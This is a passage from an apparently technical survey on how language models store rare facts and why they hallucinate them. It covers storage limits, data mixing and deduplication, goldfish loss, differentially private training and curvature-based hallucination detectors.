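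Their other tests used Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model with 2 billion weights. They trained it with LoRA, which adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. One task was to recognize 10,000 made-up 13-digit identification numbers. Another used 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify published books. The false ISBNs had real four-digit prefixes and valid check digits, so the model couldn't reject them by their format alone.

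Across twelve runs, storage was 14 to 22% above the theoretical minimum. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but didn't bring it measurably closer to the minimum, and the real ISBNs gave much the same result as the made-up numbers. In one ISBN run, the model stored about 3.4 bits per book. With that much storage, any model that recognized every real ISBN would have to accept at least 9% of the false ones.

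The theory held up less well when true claims were common. When Guo and Li shrank the pool until 30% of its strings were true, the small transformers used 40 to 45% more storage than the minimum. All these networks were trained directly to judge claims, with false ones supplied as examples. The results support the theory for that task, but chatbots mostly learn facts by predicting text, and their errors may follow a different pattern.

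### How much room facts get

Language models seem to have ample storage. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on artificial facts and found that they could store about 2 bits per parameter (weight). At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which is more than their estimate for the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined and enough for 1.6 billion birthdays at 8.5 bits each. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much random data models in the GPT family could memorize before they were full, and got a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

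These figures are for facts repeated many times in training or for data that filled the models' storage. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) notes that Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate falls to 1 bit per parameter when models are trained on each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. A singleton is repeated far fewer times than that. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would require a model with about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

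An experiment by Pan and colleagues, described by Guo and Li, illustrates the difference between a model's total storage and the storage that rare facts receive. Pan's team trained models on 400,000 invented personal profiles. The largest, with about 253 million parameters, reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters made up answers about almost all of these people. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest model had room for more than 1,200 bits per profile, probably far more than each one contained, so something other than total capacity must have limited its accuracy.

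The gap is even larger in Guo and Li's LoRA runs, where the added weights stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each, compared with about 2 bits in the small transformers. They attribute this to the restricted form of LoRA's changes, which can only adjust the existing model slightly. But *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per added parameter for Qwen2.5-1.5B on random token sequences, and this may be below the true capacity. The restricted form therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the task and training settings probably matter too.

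The storage budget in the theorem is the information the weights hold about a given set of facts, and the parameter count only sets an upper limit on it. The largest models may have enough room for many rare facts, since frontier models appear to store most of the facts researchers have tested them on.

### Rules, facts and traces of the training text

Facts also share the weights with everything else a model learns. Xu and colleagues divide the information that a model holds about its training sample into three parts, the last of which is excess memorization:

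total = rules + arbitrary facts + traces of which examples were in the sample

In a family where Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, these two facts are arbitrary, but the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother then implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. Suppose the training text states this conclusion but leaves readers to work out who the grandmother is in another family. A model that knows the rule and all the arbitrary facts can identify both grandmothers, so it can safely discard the record of which one the text named. It must keep the rule to work out relationships that the text leaves unstated, and it must keep the fact that Bob is Alice's father because it can't recover that fact from anything else.

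The separation is this clean only if the training text contains every arbitrary fact. Suppose the text gives Mia Holdner's birthday but not her neighbour's. If a model can give only Holdner's birthday, that shows which of the two was in its training text, and removing this evidence means removing her birthday from the model. For singletons, a method that removes all signs of what was in the training data must therefore also remove facts.

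Rules, facts and traces compete for space if total storage is limited. Suppose a model has room for 6,000 bits and must learn 1,000 arbitrary facts. If the rules take up 1,000 bits and there are no traces, 5 bits remain for each fact, and at full recall the model must accept at least 1 in 32 false claims. If the rules take up 2,000 bits, only 4 bits remain per fact and this minimum doubles to 1 in 16. Adding 1,000 bits of traces instead would have the same effect. This supports the critics of memorization to some extent, since removing traces could free up room for facts, but the bound doesn't show that training would use the space that way. Choosing the data more carefully may also help, and Xu and colleagues cite evidence that pruning it can improve recall.

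Xu and colleagues looked for this competition in small transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters. They trained the models on relationships like those in Alice's family, with symbols in place of names. The training data included every arbitrary fact and some of the relationships that followed from those facts. After training, they set the acceptance threshold just low enough to admit every true claim, then counted how many false versions of the arbitrary facts also passed.

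One experiment kept the number of training examples constant and changed the number of rules. Models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than models of the same size that had to learn 16 or 256. Another experiment kept the arbitrary facts the same and added more relationships that followed from them. Small and medium-sized models generally did best with an intermediate number of these relationships, so extra examples of the rules didn't always help them with the facts. Larger models were less affected in both experiments.

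These results fit the theory, but the test has a weakness. The threshold had to admit every true relationship, including those that followed from rules, so one badly learned relationship could lower it and let in many false claims. More rules may therefore have raised the number of false claims because the models learned the rules poorly, even if the facts took up as much storage as before. Xu and colleagues didn't measure the three parts of the storage directly, and they describe the evidence as qualitative.

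### What regularization does to the budget

Guo and Li argue that ordinary training leaves much less room for arbitrary facts than a model's full capacity. Several theories of machine learning link good performance on new data to weights that contain little information about the particular training examples. Common training techniques seem to limit this information too, including weight decay, stopping training early, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. If the theories are right, training should discard information about the examples whenever this barely raises the loss. It would keep rules of grammar, but a birthday that appears once would be among the first things it discards.

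Diminishing returns make this worse. Reducing the false-positive rate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4 takes one bit of storage per fact, and so does reducing it from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2,048, which removes far fewer errors. Using storage to remove the last few errors therefore does little to reduce the total loss that training minimizes. Guo and Li suggest that further training on the facts could increase the share of storage they receive.

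They argue this part of their case but don't test it by varying regularization. The argument also concerns the total information about the training data, which includes both traces and facts. Regularization that removed only traces would not harm recall.

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, calculated the effect of regularization exactly in a simple setting. Each training example is a random point with one of two labels. For most points, a rule sets the label by which side of a boundary the point is on. Coin flips set the other labels, which represent facts. The training data doesn't mark which points are which. The learner has to apply the rule to new points and reproduce the original labels of the coin-flip points.

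A learner that can only draw a straight boundary can't both learn the rule well and recall the facts well at any strength of regularization. Farné and colleagues then studied kernel methods, which label a point by comparing it with all the training points. The comparison has a linear part, which helps the learner find the rule, and a nonlinear part, which lets it fit individual exceptions. With almost no regularization, every kernel method with a nonlinear part recalls all the facts.

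How well the learner applies the rule depends on the balance between the linear and nonlinear parts of its kernel. If the linear part is too strong, the learner needs regularization to apply the rule as accurately as possible, and regularization makes it forget some of the facts. If the nonlinear part is too strong, the learner keeps all the facts but applies the rule less accurately. At one balance, it recalls every fact and achieves the best accuracy on the rule without regularization. When 10% of the labels are facts, the two parts must be about equally strong to reach this balance. The result holds exactly when the training loss is squared error. With hinge loss, no kernel fully achieves both the best accuracy on the rule and perfect recall of the facts.

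Regularization that improves performance on new data can therefore make a learner forget facts even when it has plenty of room for them, but this doesn't always happen. Farné and colleagues also trained image networks to distinguish cats from dogs, adding 1,228 pictures of cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels as the facts to memorize. They trained the networks without explicit regularization, then froze every layer except the last and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularization. With the amount that worked best on new cats and dogs, a network whose frozen layers were random forgot a substantial share of the car labels. A trained two-layer network did better on both the new pictures and the car labels, but still forgot some of the labels. A trained four-layer network recalled every car label at the setting that worked best on new pictures.

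Farné and colleagues don't know why training produced such a favourable arrangement, or whether the extra layers were responsible. They also measured success more narrowly than Guo and Li. They counted whether a network returned the labels of cars it had seen, but didn't test whether it would label an unfamiliar car just as confidently.

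## How training data and training loss decide which facts are kept

The learners in Farné and colleagues' experiments saw every fact equally often, but in pretraining text some birthdays appear thousands of times and others only once. Whether a fact ends up in the weights depends on how often it appears, how large the model is and which tokens count towards the loss. Developers can change all three before or during pretraining to make a model recall more facts or to stop it copying text.

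### Frequency and model size

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked the resulting 8,913 references against scholarly databases, and a language model judged their relevance. The quality score multiplies accuracy by relevance, so a correct and relevant reference scores 1 and a wholly invented one scores about 0.

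For 16 models of known size, Smith and colleagues fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex database, which stands in for how often the training text covers it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1. The formula predicts these scores:

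| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

A model must be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, and both figures are far larger than the largest model in the fit.

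The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores, and models of the same size can differ widely. It also measures coverage of topics rather than single facts, and a model can choose the most famous papers on each topic. Citation counts give more direct evidence about rare facts. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the papers the larger model recalled were typically more obscure.

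The smallest models filled their lists with made-up references. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. But the prompt required ten references and no commentary, which made models less likely to respond that they could recall fewer.

In *Beyond Scaling*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 12,671 facts, such as where a company has its headquarters, and counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. They combined these counts with model size and a measure of how much more often the two names appear together than chance would predict. For models with more than a billion parameters, this combination explained over 70% of the variation in closed-book accuracy. They give the example that NVIDIA's headquarters are easier to remember than Apple's, because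 the word "Apple" appears in so many other contexts. A rare fact about an obscure person may likewise be easier to learn than an equally rare fact about a celebrity.

*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different designs and sizes trained on the same data. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on infrequent ones. A benchmark of mostly common facts can therefore miss a change that affects rare ones.

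### Too many facts for one model

Adding facts to the training data can reduce the number a model recalls. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that once the facts contain more information than a model can hold, the model recalls fewer of them than it has capacity for.

Suppose a model has 8,500 bits for birthdays, enough to store 1,000 of them in full. If it trains on 2,000 birthdays and divides the space evenly, each gets 4.25 bits, which narrows the date to about 19 possibilities. Picking one at random would give the right answer for only about 105 people. *The Cost of Compression* points out that limited memory alone doesn't cause this drop. It happens if, for example, the model has to spread its storage evenly or the facts interfere with one another. A model that ignored half of the people could still recall 1,000 birthdays, though the next-token loss doesn't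 necessarily favour this.

Ye and colleagues also find that a skewed frequency distribution, like that of real text, makes the shortfall worse. One likely reason is that common facts keep repeating after the model has learned them, while rarer facts that it could learn appear too few times.

Their remedy is to select training data using only the training loss. If the loss on Mia Holdner's birthday stays close to that of a blind guess, the model isn't storing it. If the loss is already near zero, the model gains little from seeing the date again. The selection skips facts that a model of that size can't learn and emphasizes rarer facts that it can. This reduces the number of facts the model has to store and evens out their frequencies.

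On partly artificial datasets, this selection raised accuracy to the capacity limit. Ye and colleagues then trained GPT2-Small, which has 110 million parameters, from scratch on Wikipedia text with its facts marked. With selection, the model memorized 1.3 times as many facts about entities as with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the data.

The method deliberately drops from training the facts that the model is failing to learn, so only some rare facts benefit. If Holdner's birthday is dropped, the model can't recall it, even if its total score improves. The loss also doesn't measure a fact's importance, so developers could drop a rare drug's side effect while keeping a footballer's middle name. Which facts are learnable also depends on the model, so data pruned for a small model may lack facts that a larger one could have stored.

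### When a model ignores a whole source

Developers usually add a small amount of fact-rich text, such as Wikipedia, to a much larger amount of ordinary web text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a small change in this mixture can decide whether a model learns almost none of the facts or most of them.

Researchers invented biographies with five details each, including birth date and employer, and mixed them with educational web pages. When a model with 410 million parameters was trained on 1.28 million biographies, its accuracy stayed near zero if biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but reached 80% if they made up 40%. With 320,000 biographies and a fixed mixture, accuracy jumped from near zero to over 60% once models passed a certain size.

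Training for longer barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing from them after training on each one about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack with the most valuable items. Each bit of storage can go to biographies or to patterns in web text, and the best use is whichever lowers the total loss more. If r is the share of biographies in the mixture and p is the frequency of each fact within them, a bit used for facts lowers the loss by r × p. The reduction from a bit used for web text shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns.

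If a model's capacity is M and its loss on web text falls in proportion to 1/M^α, the next bit spent on web text is worth an amount proportional to (1−r)/M^(α+1). As long as this exceeds r × p, the best model of that size stores no biographies at all. Once it falls below r × p, each additional bit goes to biographies until the model has stored them all. For a small share of biographies, the minimum frequency at which a fact is worth storing therefore follows this rule:

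threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues tested the rule with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text and measured 1.152. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They also tested the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on questions from Wikidata, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of frequency. As predicted, larger models generally answered reliably about less popular subjects than smaller models did, though the strength of the effect varied between families.

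Forgetting may also contribute. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes how models gradually lose a fact between exposures. If the gap is too long, the model loses the fact before seeing it again and never stores it firmly. A smaller share of biographies lengthens these gaps, so Gu's experiments don't fully separate forgetting from competition for storage. The close match between the predicted and measured exponents favours competition. Under either explanation, a singleton is unlikely to be kept, because the model sees it once and then trains on everything else.

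One remedy from Gu and colleagues is to discard some of the biographies at random, so that the rest appear more often. The 410-million-parameter model had recalled almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million. Its accuracy rose to 23.5% when they kept a quarter of the biographies and to 39.8% when they kept 56%, but fell back to near zero when they kept 62.5%. The method improves recall of the remaining biographies by giving up the discarded ones, regardless of whom they describe.

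The other remedy adds short records to the training text. Gu and colleagues wrote records for 275,000 real people on Wikipedia, giving only each person's name, birth date and occupation. They kept the total share of biographical text at 10%. When the records totalled a tenth of the original biographies' length, the model learned four times as many facts, and at three tenths it learned twenty times as many. This method leaves nobody out, but it favours three chosen details over everything else in a biography. Repeating selected facts can also affect a model's calibration.

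### Removing duplicates

Deduplication aims to stop models from reciting text by removing repeated passages from the data before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) introduced two procedures. According to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), one removes documents that nearly match another document, and the other deletes 50-token strings that occur more than once.

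Deduplication made models emit memorized text about a tenth as often, without worsening their predictions of ordinary text. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), however, models trained on a deduplicated collection memorized only slightly less, perhaps because they went through the smaller collection one and a half times. Deduplication also misses near-copies, and *Merlin* (2026) cites a finding that an inexact duplicate adds about 80% as much to memorization as an exact one.

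Deduplication targets text that appears many times, so it should have little effect on memorization of text that appears once. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), removing near-duplicates did not significantly change counterfactual memorization, although the procedure removed only about 3% of the examples.

Deduplication could help or hurt the learning of rare facts. If fifty newspapers print the same obituary of Holdner, deduplication may leave a single copy, and her birthday may then appear too rarely for a model to learn it. But removing thousands of copies of a legal notice frees training time for other text and makes frequencies more even, as Ye and colleagues recommend. Jiang and colleagues also cite evidence that varied wording matters more than repetition for retaining facts, so losing identical copies may do little harm. These studies measured copying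 and general prediction, not recall by fact frequency, so the effect on rare facts is unmeasured.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The goldfish loss, introduced by Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, keeps every document but ignores some of the model's predictions. It averages the usual loss over only some of the tokens:

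goldfish loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ ln P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 0 for omitted tokens and 1 for all others, and |G| is the number of tokens with Gᵢ = 1. The model still uses the omitted tokens as context, but it is never directly trained to predict them. Many of the experiments use k = 4, which omits a quarter of the tokens.

Training has to omit the same tokens from the loss on every pass through a document, because otherwise the model would eventually learn them all. Hans and colleagues feed the preceding 13 tokens into a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. If the number falls below a cutoff, the next token is left out of the loss. When a passage appears on many websites, the same tokens are therefore omitted from every copy, apart from the first few tokens of the passage, where the omissions can differ.

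When the model recites a passage, it has to guess the token at each gap, and one wrong guess can make the rest of its output diverge from the original. Hans and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each memorized token with 99.9% probability, which reproduces 256 tokens exactly about 77% of the time. If the model has to guess every third token, with a 95% chance of being right each time, this falls to about 1%.

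Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating each article 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that the goldfish loss greatly reduced copying in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), it reduced copying in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters to near the level for unseen text. The 405-billion-parameter model's copying rose slightly during training, probably because it had already memorized some of the tokens omitted from the loss during its original pretraining.

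Goldfish training preserves much of a text's meaning. Hans and colleagues scored how closely the models' continuations matched the original articles in meaning. The goldfish model scored 75%, compared with 97% for ordinary training and 5% for a model that hadn't seen the articles. Goldfish training also leaves evidence of which documents were in the training data. In a separate experiment with documents repeated 50 times, a test that wrongly flagged 0.1% of unseen documents still identified 88.5% of the training documents at k = 4.

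Goldfish models did about as well as ordinary ones on general benchmarks, both in Hans's experiments and in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. Neither study measured recall of facts according to how often each fact appeared in training, so the effect on rare facts is unmeasured.

The rule suggests that facts appearing only once in the training data would be the most likely to be lost. If Holdner's birthday takes up one token and appears on one page, there is a one in four chance that the model is never directly trained to produce it. If the date takes two tokens, the chance that both count toward the loss is about 56%. Fifty reprints of the same obituary don't improve these odds, because the rule drops the same tokens from every copy. But if ten pages give the date in different words, the preceding tokens differ, and the chance that the rule drops a one-token date from all ten is about one in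 a million. Common facts should therefore be almost unaffected, which would explain why scores on general benchmarks fall so little.

Hans and colleagues noticed that if the hash used only seven preceding tokens, a model might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power". They chose 13 tokens because repeated strings of that length are rare in ordinary text. This protects common phrases but not singletons, which appear in only one wording. Developers could reduce the damage by applying the goldfish loss only to high-risk sources such as novels, as Hans and colleagues suggest.

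### Limiting the influence of each example

Differentially private training gives a mathematical guarantee about every example. In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to lower the loss, and averages it over a batch of examples. The private version, DP-SGD, adds two steps:

1. It computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that exceed a fixed length, so that no example can push the weights too far.
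2. It adds random noise to the combined gradient before updating the weights, which hides whatever influence a single example still has.

Two numbers, ε and δ, describe the strength of the guarantee. The probability of any training result with a given example in the data is at most e^ε times its probability without that example, plus δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model pretrained entirely this way, with ε of at most 2 and a negligible δ. Each protected example was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose only one sequence gives Holdner's birthday, and without it a model would guess the right date 1 time in 365. Since e² is about 7.4, the private model can be right at most 7.4 times in 365, or about 2% of the time, averaged over possible training runs. If two sequences give the date, the limit rises to about 15%. With three,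 the guarantee no longer rules out perfect recall. These limits follow from the guarantee, so a better training algorithm couldn't raise them.

Google gave the private model 50-token openings from about a million training passages and found no case in which it reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. All the comparable Gemma models trained without privacy had memorized some of their training text. But the private model scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B. Its scores on multiple-choice tests fell proportionally less, partly because guessing earns points on those tests. Gemma 3 is also a newer model with a different training recipe, so private training may not account for the whole gap.

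In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked the same models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims in them. On science topics, 39.5% of the private model's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data but had about twice as many parameters. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predated all the articles, reached 39.1%.

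They also tested how often a model must see a fact to learn it when trained with differential privacy. They invented 30 facts, such as the capital of a fictional place, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, with between 1 and 60 repetitions per pass. Without differential privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass, or 900 in total. With ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even after 900 repetitions.

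These thresholds probably overstate the problem for large-scale training. The experiment used only 580 training statements per pass, whereas VaultGemma combined about 518,000 sequences in each update, which makes the added noise much smaller relative to what the examples have in common. VaultGemma learned some trivia at ε = 2. The experiment still shows that private training can prevent a model from learning a fact even when the privacy guarantee is far too weak to rule out learning it. The damage to rare image groups that Feldman described follows the same pattern.

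Ramesh and colleagues found that private models wrote false statements in place of rare facts. They had expected the models only to produce fewer of those facts. Private training spread the models' probability over more possible next tokens, and some of that probability may have gone to wrong answers. They didn't test whether training the models to express uncertainty would help.

Applying differential privacy only during later training appears not to harm what a model already knows. When Ramesh and colleagues further trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on new Wikipedia articles, privacy did not significantly change its accuracy on articles from its pretraining. It did reduce accuracy on the new articles about AI, from 37.7% without privacy to 31.6% with ε = 8. *VaultGemma* points out that this approach leaves the pretraining text unprotected, including any private details the model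 has already memorized.

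## Whether a sharp loss marks a false belief or only a rare one

Private training limits how far any one example can move the weights. Other methods are based on how precisely the weights must be set. The loss is sharp where a small change to the weights raises it a lot, and flat where such a change hardly matters. Some researchers train models toward flat solutions, and others treat sharpness as a sign that a confident answer is false. Both approaches could work against rare facts, because a true date that appeared once in training may depend on a few finely adjusted weights.

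### Curvature

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss is lowest when w equals w*. Near that point, the loss is roughly

loss = lowest loss + ½ × c × (w − w*)²

The curvature c measures how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weight moves. Moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if the curvature is 1, and by 0.5 if it is 100.

Real models have billions of weights, and the curvature of the loss depends on the direction in which the weights move. The Hessian, H, is a table with one row and one column for each weight. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the loss's slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. When the weights are at a minimum of the loss, changing them by a small Δ raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the sharpest direction. Its trace is the sum of the curvatures along a full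 set of perpendicular directions.

### The case for flat solutions

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) traces the preference for flatness to work by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s. The argument is that flat solutions take less information to describe. If we accept a rise in loss of 0.005, a weight with a curvature of 1 can be off by 0.1, but one with a curvature of 100 can be off by only 0.01, so the sharper weight takes about 3.3 more bits to write down. By Occam's razor, the solution with the shorter description is more likely to reflect real patterns than accidents of the training examples. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also found that searching for flat minima gave the smallest gap between performance on training data and on new data in simple classification tasks.

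This argument suits rules better than arbitrary facts such as Mia Holdner's birthday, which have no shorter description.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more general objection in 2017. They showed that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a × b, where the correct multiplier is 1 and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights a = 1, b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 give identical outputs. But λmax at the minimum is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Other researchers have since developed measures of sharpness that such rescaling doesn't affect.

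### One example and the average

Training minimizes the average loss over all examples, but whether a model has memorized one birthday depends on the loss for that birthday, which can have a very different shape. Suppose a model trains on 100 obituaries, each for a different person. The loss for each obituary has a curvature of 10 along a private direction, which stores that person's birthday, and a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, which stores how obituaries are written. Each private direction affects the loss for only one obituary, so its curvature in the average loss is 0.1, while the curvature along the shared direction is still 1.

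| Direction | Curvature of one obituary's loss | Curvature of the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| That person's private direction | 10 | 0.1 |
| The shared direction | 1 | 1 |

Holdner's birthday therefore has a sharp loss on her own obituary but a nearly flat average loss. Moving the weights by 0.5 along her private direction raises the loss on her obituary by 1.25 but the average loss by only 0.0125. The same move along the shared direction raises the average loss by 0.125, ten times as much.

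Average curvature also depends on frequency. If 20 of the 100 texts gave the same birthday, its direction would have an average curvature of 2 instead of 0.1. Items that appear only once have the lowest average curvature, which is why Merullo and colleagues could suppress recitation by removing low-curvature directions, though this also impaired factual recall somewhat. If curvature were measured on one answer at a time, memorized items would instead have high curvature.

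### Detecting false answers by their sharpness

Many hallucination detectors ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. These detectors fail when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call such errors stubborn hallucinations and propose detecting them by the curvature of the loss. They hypothesize that the loss is flat for well-supported facts, because models learn these from many contexts and store them redundantly, and sharp for stubborn errors, because these come from memorizing sparse or noisy patterns.

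Calculating the Hessian for every answer would be too expensive, so Liew and colleagues use a cheaper score:

1. The model answers a question, for example with "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan", and a separate program picks out the key name.
2. They treat that name as correct and compute the gradient g of its loss for the weights in the model's last block of layers.
3. They add random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model, then compute the gradient again to get g′.
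4. They calculate the score S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)).

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the original gradient, and the cosine measures how far the noise turned it. If the length is 10, a 30-degree turn gives a score of 1.3 and a 90-degree turn gives a score of 10. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be false.

To check that the score tracks curvature, the team calculated λmax directly for 50 true answers and 50 stubborn errors from Llama-3 8B on TriviaQA. On average, λmax was 2.5 times larger for the errors. The correlation between the score and λmax was 0.855. The score is therefore a good stand-in for curvature in this sample, but this correlation does not show that curvature predicts falsehood equally well.

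For that question, Liew and colleagues report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They sampled five answers to each question and kept the questions the model answered consistently. The table compares their score with the best of six other detectors on each dataset.

| Model | Dataset | Curvature score | Best other method |
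|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| Llama-2 7B | SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.622 |
| Llama-2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3 8B | SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3 8B | Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.761 |

The score came first every time, but it had a large lead only on SQuAD, and even there it put more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. The results also depend on how answers are judged to be true. In a broader test that included inconsistent answers, the score led in all twelve comparisons when answers were marked by an automatic measure of similar meaning. When they were marked by word overlap with the reference answer, it led in six and lost on SQuAD for all three models. Some reference answers are also wrong. One published example of a stubborn hallucination is the answer "GED" to a question about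 the certificate people often earn after high school, where the dataset's answer is "elementary school education certificate".

### Confidence as another explanation

Curvature also depends on how confident a model is. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025) splits the Hessian into two parts. One part shrinks as the model puts more of its probability on a single token, whether or not that token is right. With two possible tokens, this part is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the more likely token. The product is 0.16 when p is 0.8 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

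All the answers in Liew's sample of 100 had a probability above 80%, but their probabilities could still differ considerably. If the true answers had a probability of 95% and the false ones 86%, that difference alone would make the false ones 2.5 times sharper. The other detectors don't settle the question, because none of them simply uses the model's probability for the key name.

The theory behind the score also has gaps. It assumes the gradient on the original question is zero, but the score is multiplied by the length of that gradient, so every answer would then score zero. The theory also requires the noise to be small, but at the standard setting for Llama-3 8B, the noise was about 14 times as large as the representation of the question. Noise a hundred times smaller gave almost the same AUROC on TriviaQA, and Liew and colleagues conclude that the sharpness is a large-scale feature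 of the loss. But the score may depend mostly on the length of the original gradient, which tends to be greater when the model is less sure.

Liew and colleagues have a reasonable reply to Dinh's objection, since they compare answers within one model whose weights stay fixed between measurements. This only partly solves the problem. If different weights store two facts, rescaling only one set could reverse which fact looks sharper without changing any answer. It is an empirical question whether training usually settles on a scale that makes such comparisons meaningful.

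### True but rare

Liew and colleagues acknowledge that rare facts often depend on rote memorization, so their loss may be as sharp as that of stubborn errors and could trigger false alarms. They argue that flagging such facts is a desirable caution when the stakes are high, because knowledge memorized by rote is brittle.

That is a good defence if an alarm prompts someone to look the fact up, since a doctor can check a flagged claim about a rare side effect in a minute. The defence is weak if the system hides the answer or developers train the model to stop giving it, because the patient then never hears of the side effect. Brittleness also describes how the model stores a claim, not whether the claim is true, so the model's memory of Holdner's birthday as 1 April can be brittle and still correct.

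The published AUROC figures don't measure how serious the problem is, because a detector that recognizes only rarity could score equally well. Suppose a model gives 1,000 consistent answers. Of these, 800 concern common facts and 90% are right, while 200 concern rare facts and 40% are right. A detector that flags only the rare answers, and flags all of them, catches 120 of the 200 false answers. It also wrongly flags 80 of the 800 true ones, including every correct answer about a rare fact. Its AUROC is 0.75, in the middle of the range that Liew and colleagues report, even though it can't distinguish true from false among the rare answers.

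Only a comparison of true and false answers about equally rare subjects could show whether a sharp loss marks a false belief or only a rare one, and Liew and colleagues don't divide any of their results by frequency. Their closest test uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. People repeat these falsehoods often, so a detector of rarity should miss them. The curvature score reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70, which suggests that it detects something other than rarity. But the flat-facts hypothesis doesn't predict this result either, because popular misconceptions appear in many contexts and a model should store them redundantly. On Llama-3 8B, a method that relies on the model's own estimate that its answer is false scored 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the curvature score.

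Any such method will probably fail to detect misprints, because a model that learns a date from a single page stores it the same way whether or not it is correct. Curvature might still help detect errors that the model makes up itself and that appear in no training text.

### Training for flatness

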